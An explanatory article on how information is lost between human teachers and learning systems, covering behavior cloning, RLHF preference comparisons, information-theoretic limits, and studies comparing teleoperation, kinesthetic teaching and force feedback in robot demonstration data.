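# What human demonstrations and feedback fail to tell a learning system

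## What reaches a learner from a human teacher, and how can information be lost?

People teach computer systems skills and goals that they usually cannot express in rules exact enough for a computer to follow, such as how a robot arm should plug in a charger or what makes a language model's answers useful. There are two main ways to teach. In demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the system learns to imitate the recording. In judgment, the system makes one or more attempts, and the teacher marks them or picks the better one. Many robots that handle objects learn from demonstrations, while chatbots typically learn from both.

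Whether a person teaches by demonstration or by feedback, the learner receives only a record of the teaching, not the teacher's intention. Every record leaves out some information. Collecting more records supplies some of it, but the rest stays missing no matter how many are collected.

### Learning from demonstrations

The learner ends up with a *policy*, a rule for turning what it observes into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a minimal example. The observation is the room temperature, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and one policy is to run the heater below 70°F and stop it otherwise. A robot's policy turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns a prompt into text.

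A *demonstration* is a recording of a person performing the task, usually a sequence of observations and actions. To record one on a robot arm, the teacher can move the arm by hand (*kinesthetic teaching*) or control it with a joystick, a headset or a second arm (*teleoperation*). For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote.

The plainest way to use such recordings is *behavior cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. In the form that *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives for policies that output probabilities, training minimizes the average of

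$$-\log \pi(a \mid h, g)$$

over the recorded steps. Here $a$ is the demonstrated action, $h$ the recent history, $g$ the task, and $\pi$ the probability that the policy gives to that action. The number is small when the policy would probably have done what the teacher did. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the charger ends up in the socket. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) spells out what the method takes for granted: the expert acts optimally, and the learner can infer the correct action directly from the demonstration data. That last assumption is a strong one.

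### Learning from judgments

A *reward function* is a rule that scores situations or behavior and so defines the learner's goal. Lambert's thermostat, for example, gets 1 point whenever the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy to collect more of them.

Nobody has a one-line rule for a helpful answer. People can, however, read two answers and say which is better, and that judgment is a *preference comparison*. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which each answer has a hidden score $r$ and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

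$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scored option a 75% probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Lambert notes that only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses this formula. Developers start with a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating written answers. They collect comparisons and fit a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, so that the formula makes the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Then they train the language model to write answers that score well. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model behind the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released, Lambert gives about 10,000 written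 examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the final stage. He calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

### Teaching as a chain

Both routes have the same shape. Call what the person wants and knows $W$, what the person does or says $B$, what the equipment records $R$, and what the learner extracts $L$:

$$W \to B \to R \to L$$

In the charger example, $W$ includes both the fact that the plug must go all the way in and the feel of a plug caught on the rim. $B$ is the teacher's hand movements. $R$ is a log file and some video. $L$ is whatever training stores in the policy's weights.

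Theorists divide the path from teacher to learner into different steps. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models two steps within the person, who compresses values into a judgment and then expresses that judgment as feedback. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) models a single human step between the true target and the learned parameters. Both rely on the *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory.

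Stating it requires one quantity. The *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and unrelated quantities share zero bits. If each stage of the chain depends on earlier stages only through the stage just before it, then

$$I(W;L) \le I(W;R) \le I(W;B).$$

No later step can add information about the first. The learner may clean, compress or rearrange the log to make it far more usable, but no computation on the log will produce facts about the teacher's wishes that the log lacks. A larger network or a longer training run does not change this. Cao also concludes that the total information transmitted cannot exceed what the most limited step transmits. Doubling the recording rate does little if the teacher never had a clear view of the socket.

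The inequality applies only when everything the learner finds out about $W$ comes through the chain. A robot that practices and senses whether the plug has seated has a second source, as does a language model that runs the code it has written. Rodriguez Dominguez shows that a second source increases the total information whenever it carries something about the target that the human signal lacked. (Both papers also derive lower bounds on the learner's error under stronger assumptions.) The inequality also limits only how much information gets through, regardless of which information matters. A record can preserve nearly everything about a movement and omit the one fact on which the task depends.

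### Four losses in one charger lesson

In *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a robot grasps a charging plug and inserts it into a power strip, starting from 38 demonstrations. Each action consists of six numbers for the motion and one for the gripper. If a teacher records 38 such demonstrations and the resulting policy fails, there are at least four separate explanations.

The log may have had no column for force. This is *omission*, where the equipment does not record something that mattered in the teacher's behavior. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, says that kinesthetic teaching records joint states, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and gripper commands. It does not list force separately. Yet inserting a plug takes both accurate alignment and enough push to overcome the socket's resistance, as *Imp-ACT* (2026) explains, and sideways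 force is mainly a sign that the plug is out of line. A teacher who feels the sideways force corrects the angle, but the log shows the correction without the force that prompted it. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) reports that collection systems for contact tasks increasingly add force or touch readings to the motion data.

*Distortion* occurs when the log contains a number that is wrong, or at least is not what the teacher would have done with bare hands. *ExoStart* (2025), which collects demonstrations through a wearable exoskeleton, lists restricted operator feedback, system complexity and latency among the inherent limits of teleoperation. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a robot hand moving at 5 centimeters a second is already 1 centimeter beyond where the operator sees it, so a sensible operator slows down and stops often near the socket. Behavior cloning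 then teaches the robot to do the same. Small errors in converting a human pose into a robot pose do more damage once the plug touches something, because they can change the contact force or spoil the grasp, as *SkillWeave* (2026) points out.

Suppose instead that the log is complete and accurate, and that every demonstration ends with the plug in the left-hand socket. The teacher may have wanted the left socket, the nearest one, or the one that keeps the cable off the floor, and on this table those are all the same socket. This is *ambiguity*, which means that several goals fit the record equally well. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and the teacher's goal is not identifiable from these recordings. Theorists have made this problem precise for reward functions in general. Judgments can be ambiguous too. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training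 language models to reason, observes that a right-or-wrong mark gives the same value to a vast number of different solutions, so the learner cannot tell from it where or why the reasoning failed. Similarly, a robot may get the same zero for a failed insertion whether it missed the socket, tilted the plug or let go too soon.

The last way information is lost is *missing coverage*. The teacher is good at plugging in chargers, so the plug never jams during recording, and the policy has no example of what to do when it jams. The policy is also more likely than the teacher to cause a jam. *Physical AI* explains that each action changes what the robot sees next, so a slightly misaligned grasp can lead to a view that appears nowhere in the training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the resulting mismatch *covariate shift* and ranks it among the main obstacles to relying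 on cloned policies. In a demonstration in *TA-VLA* (2025), however, an arm inserting an electric-vehicle charger detects a failed attempt from the torque in its joints and succeeds on the second try. Such a recovery requires both a signal that reveals the failure and a usable response to it, and a torque sensor supplies only the signal.

The four losses can occur together, and they look alike from the outside because the charger ends up on the floor in each case. Telling them apart is useful because the usual remedy, recording more data, affects them differently.

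### What more data of the same kind repairs

Collecting more demonstrations averages out the random part of a distortion but not the systematic part. If the teacher's hand shakes, so that each recorded socket position is off by about 2 millimeters in a random direction, the average over $n$ demonstrations is off by about $2/\sqrt{n}$ millimeters, or 0.2 millimeters after a hundred demonstrations. If the interface also shifts every position 3 millimeters to the right, the average settles on a point 3 millimeters to the right of the socket, and even ten thousand demonstrations only make the learner more certain of that wrong position.

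For ambiguity the reason is visible in Bayes' rule. Let $G_1$ be "use the left socket" and $G_2$ be "use the nearest socket". After demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_n$, with the demonstrations independent once the goal is fixed, the odds between the two goals are

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(G_2 \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(d_i \mid G_1)}{P(d_i \mid G_2)}.$$

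If both goals lead to the same behavior on this table, every factor in the product is 1, so even a million demonstrations leave the odds unchanged. Omitting information from the log has the same effect. If we compare "the teacher pushed gently" with "the teacher pushed hard" instead of the two goals, and the log looks the same in both cases, every factor is again 1.

If a judge picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, more votes can make up for the judge's errors, as long as those errors are independent. Each vote for answer A multiplies the odds that A is better by 3, and each vote for answer B divides them by 3. If the odds start even, a lead of five votes for A raises them to 243 to 1.

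More demonstrations can fill gaps in coverage, but slowly. If a plug jams once in 1,000 insertions, 38 demonstrations have about a 4% chance of containing a jam, and 3,000 have about a 95% chance. If the teacher deletes the failed takes, no number of demonstrations will help. Jamming the plug on purpose a few times would take much less effort. *SkillWeave* therefore treats coverage and diversity as no less important than the number of demonstrations. New situations can also resolve ambiguity. If the teacher turns the power strip around so that the left socket is no longer the nearest, one more demonstration shows whether the goal is the left socket or the nearest one.

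Richer records are not always worth the expense. In *On the informativeness of supervision signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2023) used theory and more than a million crowdsourced annotations to compare plain image labels ("dog") with graded ones ("most likely a dog, possibly a wolf"). Graded labels carry more information but cost more to collect. In their analysis, plain labels were the better choice when data were plentiful, and graded labels were better when examples were few or the system would face unfamiliar cases.

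### Counting what one demonstration and one comparison carry

A 10-second demonstration, recorded 50 times a second from an arm with 7 joints, contains

$$10 \times 50 \times 7 = 3{,}500$$

numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 56,000 bits of storage. The information is much less, since a joint barely moves in a fiftieth of a second and each reading nearly repeats the one before. And if the numbers are joint angles alone, they may contain nothing about how hard the teacher pushed.

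A comparison is tiny beside that. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) puts the ceiling at 1 bit for each pairwise question and expects the yield to fall as the learner's picture of the reward improves. The exact amount follows from a formula that *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses to decide which pairs to show a person:

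$$I(\theta;Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(Y \mid \theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown reward, $Y$ is the judge's choice, and $H$ is *entropy*, the uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the judge will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given the exact reward, which comes from noise in the judge's choices.

Suppose that the two choices look equally likely beforehand, so $H(Y) = 1$. A judge who never errs adds no noise, and the comparison carries the full bit. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, the noise term is

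$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81,$$

which leaves about 0.19 bits. It takes at least five such comparisons to match one clean one. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had come with a single comparison of this quality, the whole set would have carried at most about 6,200 bits about what the judges wanted, less than a kilobyte. Predictable questions yield less still: when the learner is already 90% sure of the choice, even a perfect judge supplies only 0.47 bits.

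The size of a record is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness. Suppose the teacher compares two attempts on the turned-around power strip, one ending in the left socket and one in the nearest, and says which is better. The answer carries at most one bit, but that information is missing from the original 38 demonstrations, even though each contains 3,500 numbers.

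## What do teleoperation and kinesthetic teaching each leave out?

In the charger lesson, teleoperation and kinesthetic teaching can both produce a file of camera images, positions and commands. But each interface changes how the teacher moves and omits different information from the file.

### Teleoperation, from hand to file

Suppose the teacher holds a VR controller and wants the plug to move 2 centimeters to the left. The headset tracks the teacher's hand, and software converts the hand movement into a target for the robot's gripper and then into joint angles. The motors follow, a camera films the result, and the teacher watches the picture and decides what to do next. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, summarize the process as

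$$(s,a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_{\mathcal H}(s), \rho).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the recorded action, $\pi_{\mathcal H}$ the person's own way of acting, $\rho$ the physics of the scene, and $\phi_x$ the change that interface $x$ makes. Behavior cloning copies the output of $\phi_x$, so the policy picks up the interface's quirks along with the teacher's skill.

Delay is one such quirk. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), a report on data collection at the robot maker AgiBot, calculates total delay by adding the time to send the command, process it, move the slowest body part the task needs, and return the video. Smoothing filters that take under 0.01 milliseconds to compute can make the motion lag by more than 200 milliseconds. In the team's simulation, operators needed about 13 seconds to reach a 2-centimeter target with no added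 delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added, and 62 seconds with 800. Delay affects fast tasks more. In *ExtremControl* (2026), operators steering a humanoid robot returned 80% of ping-pong balls at a total delay of about 50 milliseconds and 20% at about 200.

Delay during recording also affects the trained policy. *OpenHLM* (2026) describes a test on one task, placing a cola, with 40 demonstrations and a separate policy for each delay setting. The policy got through 67% of the task at a delay of 0.2 seconds but only 13% at 0.6 seconds. With no delay, the humanoid stuttered and stomped as it walked, so zero was not the best setting either.

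The teacher's view matters too, since the robot's hand can hide the object. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices put a simulated mug in a box. Six of them saw the robot hand in its real shape and succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts. Another six saw only dots at the fingertips and joints, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 441. With six people per group, the gap is only suggestive. Whether the extra successes helped the trained policy depended on its input. The policy trained on demonstrations from the highlighted view was the weakest of the novice-trained policies (46.3% success) when it received a 3D scan of the scene, and the strongest (57.3%) when it received the dots. An operator standing beside the robot gets a better view, but may react to things that the robot's cameras do not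 record.

The way an interface maps the teacher's hand to the robot also affects the recording. Many interfaces copy changes in hand position, and the teacher presses a button to disengage, brings the hand back and re-engages, like lifting a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Each release can add a pause to the recording. Joysticks split a movement into separate shifts and turns. If hand controllers must also steer the robot's base, waist and head, the teacher moves one part at a time. The Maniformer team's operators took a median of 35.7 seconds to lift an item from the floor and place it on a table behind the robot. They took 16.7 seconds when software controlled the waist and the headset controlled the base and head. Much of the step-by-step motion in the slower recordings therefore came from the controls.

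The controls may also cover fewer joints than the robot has. Six numbers fix a gripper's position and orientation, but an arm with seven joints can usually reach the same gripper pose with its elbow in many places. As Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024) explain in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing*, a file of gripper poses alone omits that choice, so it wouldn't show that the teacher would have raised an elbow to clear a lamp. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, address this by having the operator move a small replica of the robot's arms and torso, whose joint angles serve as a preferred posture. In their VR mode, however, the operator wears the headset around the neck, and software points the robot's head at a spot 20 centimeters above the midpoint between the grippers, or above one chosen hand. The robot's recorded gaze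 therefore doesn't show where the operator was looking.

Robot hands with many fingers make the mapping even harder. In the hammer task of *ImMimic* (2025), operators succeeded in at most 30% of attempts with two such hands. They did better with simple grippers, and policies trained on the gripper data also did better.

A successful recording can therefore contain a lot of unnecessary motion. The Maniformer team tested how much of this motion a policy copies by training policies on 100 demonstrations of moving blocks, with up to 80% replaced by recordings that contained pauses and detours. At 80%, the robot's average wrist path was 0.215 meters longer in the demonstrations and 0.194 meters longer in the policy's runs, so the policy kept about 90% of the extra distance. It smoothed out more than half of the added jerkiness but took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3. The experiment covered only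 one task and one type of policy. Still, the detours are a systematic distortion, so more recordings from the same interface would contain more of them.

### Kinesthetic teaching, from hand to file

In kinesthetic teaching, the motors cancel the arm's weight while the teacher pushes the arm through the task. The teacher has no video delay to deal with and no mapping from controls to arm motion to learn, and can position the elbow as well as the gripper.

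In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher moves the arm, so the robot's controller issues no movement commands to record. Li and colleagues recover the commands by resetting the scene and replaying the motion. At each moment, the command is the recorded pose minus the robot's current pose. This works while the arm moves through free space, but it can fail when the arm presses on something, because a position does not show how hard the teacher pushed. To press the pump of a sanitizer bottle, the robot needed a second replay with a correction added, and the resulting commands were jerky.

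Replay also removes the teacher from the camera images, which *Ark* (2025), a software framework for robot learning, gives as one reason to use it. *KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) considers replay infeasible for longer tasks and instead uses software to erase the teacher from the video and fill in the background. Policies trained on the edited video succeeded in 134 of 180 trials across nine tasks, while those trained on the unedited video succeeded in none, because the teacher was present in training but not in testing. More recordings from the same camera would not have solved this, since the teacher would have been in those too.

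Guiding a robot hand this way takes both of the operator's hands. In *KineDex*, the right hand moves four robot fingers through straps, and the left hand moves the thumb. A task for two robot hands would therefore need another person or another interface. With one robot hand, operators completed 98 of 100 attempts across five tasks, compared with 39 of 100 by teleoperation through a headset. They plugged in a charger in 18 of 20 attempts by hand guidance and 0 of 20 by teleoperation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing sense of touch and the unnatural remote camera view in teleoperation.

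Large or heavy robot arms are tiring to push, and fast movements can be dangerous for someone holding them. A teacher who watches only the gripper may leave the rest of the arm in a position that makes the next step awkward.

With either interface, joint sensors with the wrong zero point can corrupt the recording. Maniformer added such errors to recordings of a test-tube handover. When every recording had an error but the errors canceled out across the dataset, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials. With 25 correct recordings and 75 faulty ones, it succeeded in 66.7%, about as often as with 100 correct ones. The canceling errors still hurt performance because each recording paired its images and actions with the wrong joint readings.

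### Which recordings train better policies?

Li and colleagues compared kinesthetic teaching with two kinds of teleoperation, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse (a small joystick that controls movement and rotation). One demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations per interface for each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing a sanitizer pump. The researchers trained a policy on each set and tested each policy 20 times.

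Kinesthetic data gave the best policies for the drawer and the glass, but did worse on the pump, where replay had produced jerky commands. In the drawer and glass tasks, the kinesthetic recordings had more *action consistency*, meaning that the robot did similar things in similar situations. Teleoperated recordings generally had more *state diversity*, meaning that they covered more varied situations. To measure inconsistency, the researchers took each recorded action $a$, found the $K$ recorded steps in which the robot's position was most similar, and averaged

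$$\left(a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat a_k\right)^2$$

over the dataset, where $\hat a_k$ are the actions at those similar steps. If the gripper moves left by 1 centimeter in four similar situations, the result is 0. If it moves by 2, 0, 2 and 0 centimeters, the average move is the same but the result is 1. The measure ignores the camera images, so it also counts sensible reactions to a different scene as inconsistency.

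Inconsistent actions are a problem for behavior cloning. Suppose a lamp stands between the gripper and the socket, and the teacher passes it on the left in half the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. A policy that predicts the average action drives the gripper into the lamp. The policies in this study could represent both routes, but 100 demonstrations would provide only about 50 examples of each.

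Diversity matters because of covariate shift, in which a robot drifts away from the recorded paths and has no example to follow. A teleoperator who strays and comes back provides such an example, but it helps only if the recorded action leads back toward the goal. The Maniformer experiment shows that a policy can also learn the detour. Ideally, the demonstrations cover many situations and show a consistent, sensible action in each.

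Li and colleagues therefore mixed a small amount of kinesthetic data with a larger amount of VR data for the drawer and the glass. The best policies trained on the mixtures outperformed those trained on a single kind of data by 20% on average. For the glass, a mixture of 100 demonstrations reached 75% success, 5 percentage points higher than 100 kinesthetic demonstrations, a difference of one success in 20 trials. The case for mixing is plausible, but two tasks and one demonstrator are too few to establish the best proportions.

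### Which interface is easier to use?

In the same study, 12 university students tried all three interfaces. They needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more physically demanding. Most would still choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset.

Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared kinesthetic teaching with teaching by joystick and by sensor-tracked hand gestures. Eight participants recorded 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times.

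| Task | Kinesthetic | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The percentages are the share of replays that succeeded, and the times are average demonstration lengths. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental demand of kinesthetic teaching at 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. The joystick was the least physically demanding.

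Vanc and colleagues measured whether the robot could repeat a recording in the scene where the person had made it, but they did not train a policy. A slow joystick recording with a pause after every step can replay perfectly and still teach a policy to pause, so the joystick's 99.2% on the peg task does not mean that the joystick is the best source of training data. Neither study included objects that move on their own, a gap that *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies in most earlier comparisons of teleoperation interfaces.

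### How cost shapes what teams record

Kinesthetic teaching with replay occupies the robot at least twice per demonstration, while teleoperation occupies it once. Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that teleoperation is still widely used, including in large data-collection factories. But it still occupies one robot and one person, and Potter believes only a fraction of the data is useful for training. Operators also need time to learn. The Maniformer team followed six people, who went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. In the team's small equipment test, users felt discomfort after about 19 minutes in a VR headset and about 62 minutes at an ordinary screen.

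According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks is 3,500 hours long. The Maniformer team has about 207,000 collection records.

One way to collect more hours of demonstrations is to record people without a robot. The robot that Tao and colleagues built costs under $15,000, while their wearable recording kit costs under $1,000. The kit records head and gripper poses, the gripper opening and camera images, but no robot joint angles. A startup called Shift offered free apartment cleaning in New York, and its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps. Other companies pay people to wear gloves or exoskeletons that capture more about each action.

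The better purchase depends on the task. For picking up clothes, data from 15 simple kits may well be more useful than data from a single robot. But if plugging in a charger depends on a signal that the kits do not record, using 15 of them will produce a larger dataset that still lacks that signal.

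## What happens when force and touch are not recorded?

Someone plugging in a charger by hand feels the prongs catch on the faceplate, shifts the plug until it drops into the slots, and then pushes harder. Teleoperation can lose this information at two points. An operator who holds a controller in midair cannot feel the plug, so the demonstration gets worse. If the robot then saves positions but no forces, a policy trained on the recording cannot learn how hard to press. Each loss needs its own fix, because a force sensor on the robot doesn't help an operator who never receives its readings, and a teacher who feels everything can still produce a recording that contains only positions.

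### Why positions do not show how hard the robot pressed

Many robot arms use a controller that behaves like a spring. The operator or the policy sends a commanded position, and the motors pull the gripper toward it with a force of

$$F = k\,(x_{\text{commanded}} - x_{\text{actual}}).$$

$k$ is the stiffness, in newtons per meter. Working controllers also add a damping force, which is zero when the gripper is still. In free space the gripper reaches the commanded position, so the gap and the force both fall to zero. A rigid surface stops the gripper short of it, so the gap remains and the motors keep pushing.

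Suppose that $k$ is 500 newtons per meter and the plug needs a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a liter of water. The gap must then be

$$x_{\text{commanded}} - x_{\text{actual}} = \frac{10}{500} = 0.02 \text{ meters},$$

so the operator has to command a position 2 centimeters beyond the surface. A 5-newton press takes a command 1 centimeter beyond it, and a 20-newton press takes 4 centimeters. The gripper's actual position is the same in all three cases, because the surface holds it there.

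A policy trained on the actual positions learns to command the position of the surface itself. This leaves no gap between the commanded and actual positions, so there is no force, and the plug just rests against the socket. Ten thousand more recordings would only repeat the same position. The equation also explains why replaying recorded positions failed on the sanitizer pump.

A commanded position does not specify a force, because the force it produces also depends on the controller's stiffness. A command that presses with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per meter presses with 20 newtons at 1,000. A file of commands is therefore useful only with the controller that produced it or one that behaves like it.

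### Rebuilding the command from measured force

If the robot measures force, software can run the spring equation backward. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, did this for a robot hand. The teacher moved one or two of its fingers directly and so felt the contact, while a sensor at the base of each fingertip measured the force. For every recorded step, the software then computed a new target,

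$$x_{\text{target}} = x_{\text{observed}} + K_f f,$$

where $f$ is the force of the finger on the object and $K_f$ sets how far the target moves per unit of force. The researchers tuned $K_f$ by hand until the robot could repeat the demonstrations, and settled on 1/220 for all six tasks. With positions in meters and forces in newtons, each newton moves the target about 4.5 millimeters into the object. The equation assumes slow movement and ignores friction and soft surfaces.

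The robot then repeated the task alone by following the new targets, a *force-matched replay* that reproduces the pressure as well as the path. Policies trained on these targets succeeded in 76% of trials on average, ranging from 90% for sliding a cube along a surface to 57% for opening an AirPods case. Policies trained on the observed positions succeeded in almost no trials.

Both kinds of policy received the same camera images and force readings and differed only in the action they learned to output, so the failures did not come from a lack of sensing. In most tasks, the position-trained policy moved the fingers to the object and then applied no force. In the nut task, however, it unscrewed the nut in 23 of 30 trials by pushing on the corners, but it never gripped the nut to take it away.

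### Using the gap when there is no force sensor

Teleoperation has an advantage here because the robot can record both the operator's command and the position it reached. The difference between the two is the gap in the spring equation, so the data may contain evidence of force even without a force sensor. Whether a policy benefits depends on which recorded values the developers use.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of policy on a low-cost pair of robot arms in *Mind the Gap*. The first learned to predict actual positions. The second received actual positions but predicted commands. The third also predicted commands, but received the latest command along with the actual position, so it could work out the gap between the two. The results below are for policies built on π0, a large pretrained model that turns images and an instruction into robot actions.

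| Task | Predicts positions | Predicts commands | Predicts commands and receives the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a stiff microwave button | 0/20 | 18/20 | 20/20 |
| Insert a plug, holes visible | 0/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Insert a plug, holes hidden | 0/20 | 8/20 | 16/20 |
| Wipe off all the ink | 1/20 | 4/20 | 18/20 |

Predicting the operator's commands was enough for the button and the visible socket, where the robot mainly had to produce a force. With the visible socket, the operator had squeezed the plug by commanding the gripper to close to a width narrower than the plug. The policy trained on positions closed the gripper only to the recorded width, which was the width of the plug. Without a squeeze, the plug slipped during insertion.

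Inserting a plug into a hidden hole and wiping with an eraser also require the robot to detect the state of the contact. The policy without the gap often started pushing hard before the plug was lined up, or moved the eraser sideways before pressing it firmly enough. The policy given the gap could distinguish a plug stuck on the faceplate from one sliding into the socket.

The gap can also reveal weight. In another test, the robot lifted identical-looking objects from a conveyor belt and sorted them by weight, either 50 or 350 grams, so guessing would get about half right. Using a smaller type of policy, it sorted 17 of 33 objects correctly when trained on positions, 20 of 36 when trained on commands, and 41 of 46 when it also received the gap.

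The gap is only an indirect measure of force. When the arm pressed slowly on a scale, the gap tracked the force closely, but the stiffness in the vertical direction changed by 81% between two arm postures, so no single constant converts the gap into newtons. Delay, friction and the weight of a held object also create a gap, even in midair. A policy has to learn how to interpret the gap for a particular robot and controller, and Xu and colleagues did not test transfer to other hardware. The wearable recording kits described in the previous section cannot capture the gap because they record only the motion that took place.

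The method also prevents operators from feeling contact. To compensate, the researchers gave them a side view for the hidden plug and the wiping task, and told them each object's weight for the sorting task.

### What changes when the operator can feel the contact

In *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the force an operator feels. One operator inserted a two-pin plug with a robot, using a desktop controller whose motors can push back on the hand. The researchers collected 162 demonstrations with this force feedback on and 162 with it off, and changed nothing else. The robot saved touch readings in both conditions, so both datasets contained the same types of measurements.

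Even so, the recorded touch data did not make up for an operator who could not feel the plug. The team's own policy, which has separate pathways for steady contact and sudden collisions, succeeded in 29 of 30 trials when trained on demonstrations given with feedback on, and in 21 of 30 when trained on those given with it off. A simpler policy that just added the touch readings to its other inputs fell from 17 successes to 7.

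The recorded forces suggest why. The peak force in a demonstration averaged 10.0 newtons with feedback (standard deviation 2.2) and 16.7 newtons without it (standard deviation 7.1). More recordings would average out much of the scatter in the demonstrations without feedback, but not the 6.7-newton increase in average peak force.

This is good evidence, but only for one operator and one plug. The researchers wanted to test more tasks, but without feedback operators succeeded less than 30% of the time with a key, a three-pin plug, a USB connector and an Ethernet connector. That made it impractical to collect enough successful demonstrations, so there were no policies to compare. Feedback may well matter more for those four tasks than for the two-pin plug, because without it there were so few successful demonstrations to learn from.

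An operator can feel some feedback without a force sensor. *ACE-F* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has the operator hold the end of a small motorized arm, which software pulls toward the robot's actual position as if a spring joined the two. The pull conveys the same gap between command and execution, but to the operator instead of the policy. Fast movement can open this gap without any contact, so the software weakens the pull as the robot speeds up.

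The researchers collected 50 demonstrations with feedback on and 50 with it off for each of three simulated tasks, and trained a policy on each set.

| Simulated task | Operator success, on / off | Policy success, on / off |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 96% / 96% | 95% / 60% |
| Stack two blocks | 95.8% / 72% | 52.6% / 30% |
| Wipe a table | 100% / 76% | 75% / 65% |

In the lifting task, operators succeeded equally often with and without feedback, yet the policies trained on their recordings were 35 percentage points apart. With feedback, they took 7.0 seconds instead of 8.9, and Yan and colleagues think the operators' actions may also have been more consistent. Judging the recordings only by whether the operator succeeded would have shown no difference between the two sets.

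In wiping, feedback helped the operator more than the policy. Without it, operators pressed so hard that one of the arm's joints buckled. The policy percentages appear to come from roughly 20 trials each, so the 10-point gap in wiping would be only two successes. I put more weight on lifting and stacking for that reason. The team also trained a real robot to sort cans, with 66.7% success, but did not train a version without feedback.

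Force feedback can help an operator without pushing on the hand. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that displays force readings in the operator's headset and vibrates the fingertips of the operator's gloves on contact. In a gear-assembly task, the operator completed 93 of 100 attempts in 65 minutes with this feedback and 85 of 100 in 75 minutes without it. That is about 86 successful demonstrations an hour instead of 68.

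The time saved with feedback is useful, but the difference in success is less certain. If feedback made no difference, a gap of at least 8 successes would still occur about 7% of the time. The researchers did not train a policy on the recordings made without feedback, so the experiment shows only that the operator worked faster, and perhaps more reliably, with feedback.

### The shape of a contact

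A force reading can measure how hard an object presses on the fingertip without showing the object's outline. Fingertips also feel edges and patches, which is how a person finds the right button on a remote control in the dark. Even a teleoperation system with good force feedback usually leaves out this detail.

In *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) restored touch feedback to the robot's operator with a fingertip display of 32 tiny domes. A soft, camera-based sensor on the robot's finger records where an object touches it, and the display inflates the matching domes under the operator's finger. Operators always received ordinary force feedback. The researchers varied only the display, which could stay off, inflate all at once, inflate in two halves or show the full pattern.

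In one task, ten people rolled a peg forward and back without seeing it. With the display off, they often lost track of the peg and slipped off it. The full pattern reduced their average time by 33% and brought their movements 28% closer to those they made with a bare finger.

The researchers then trained one policy on recordings with the full pattern and another on recordings with the display off, and tested each until it had succeeded 12 times. The first policy needed 13 attempts and the second needed 19, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The evidence on speed is stronger, because the first policy was 29% faster on average and the difference was statistically significant.

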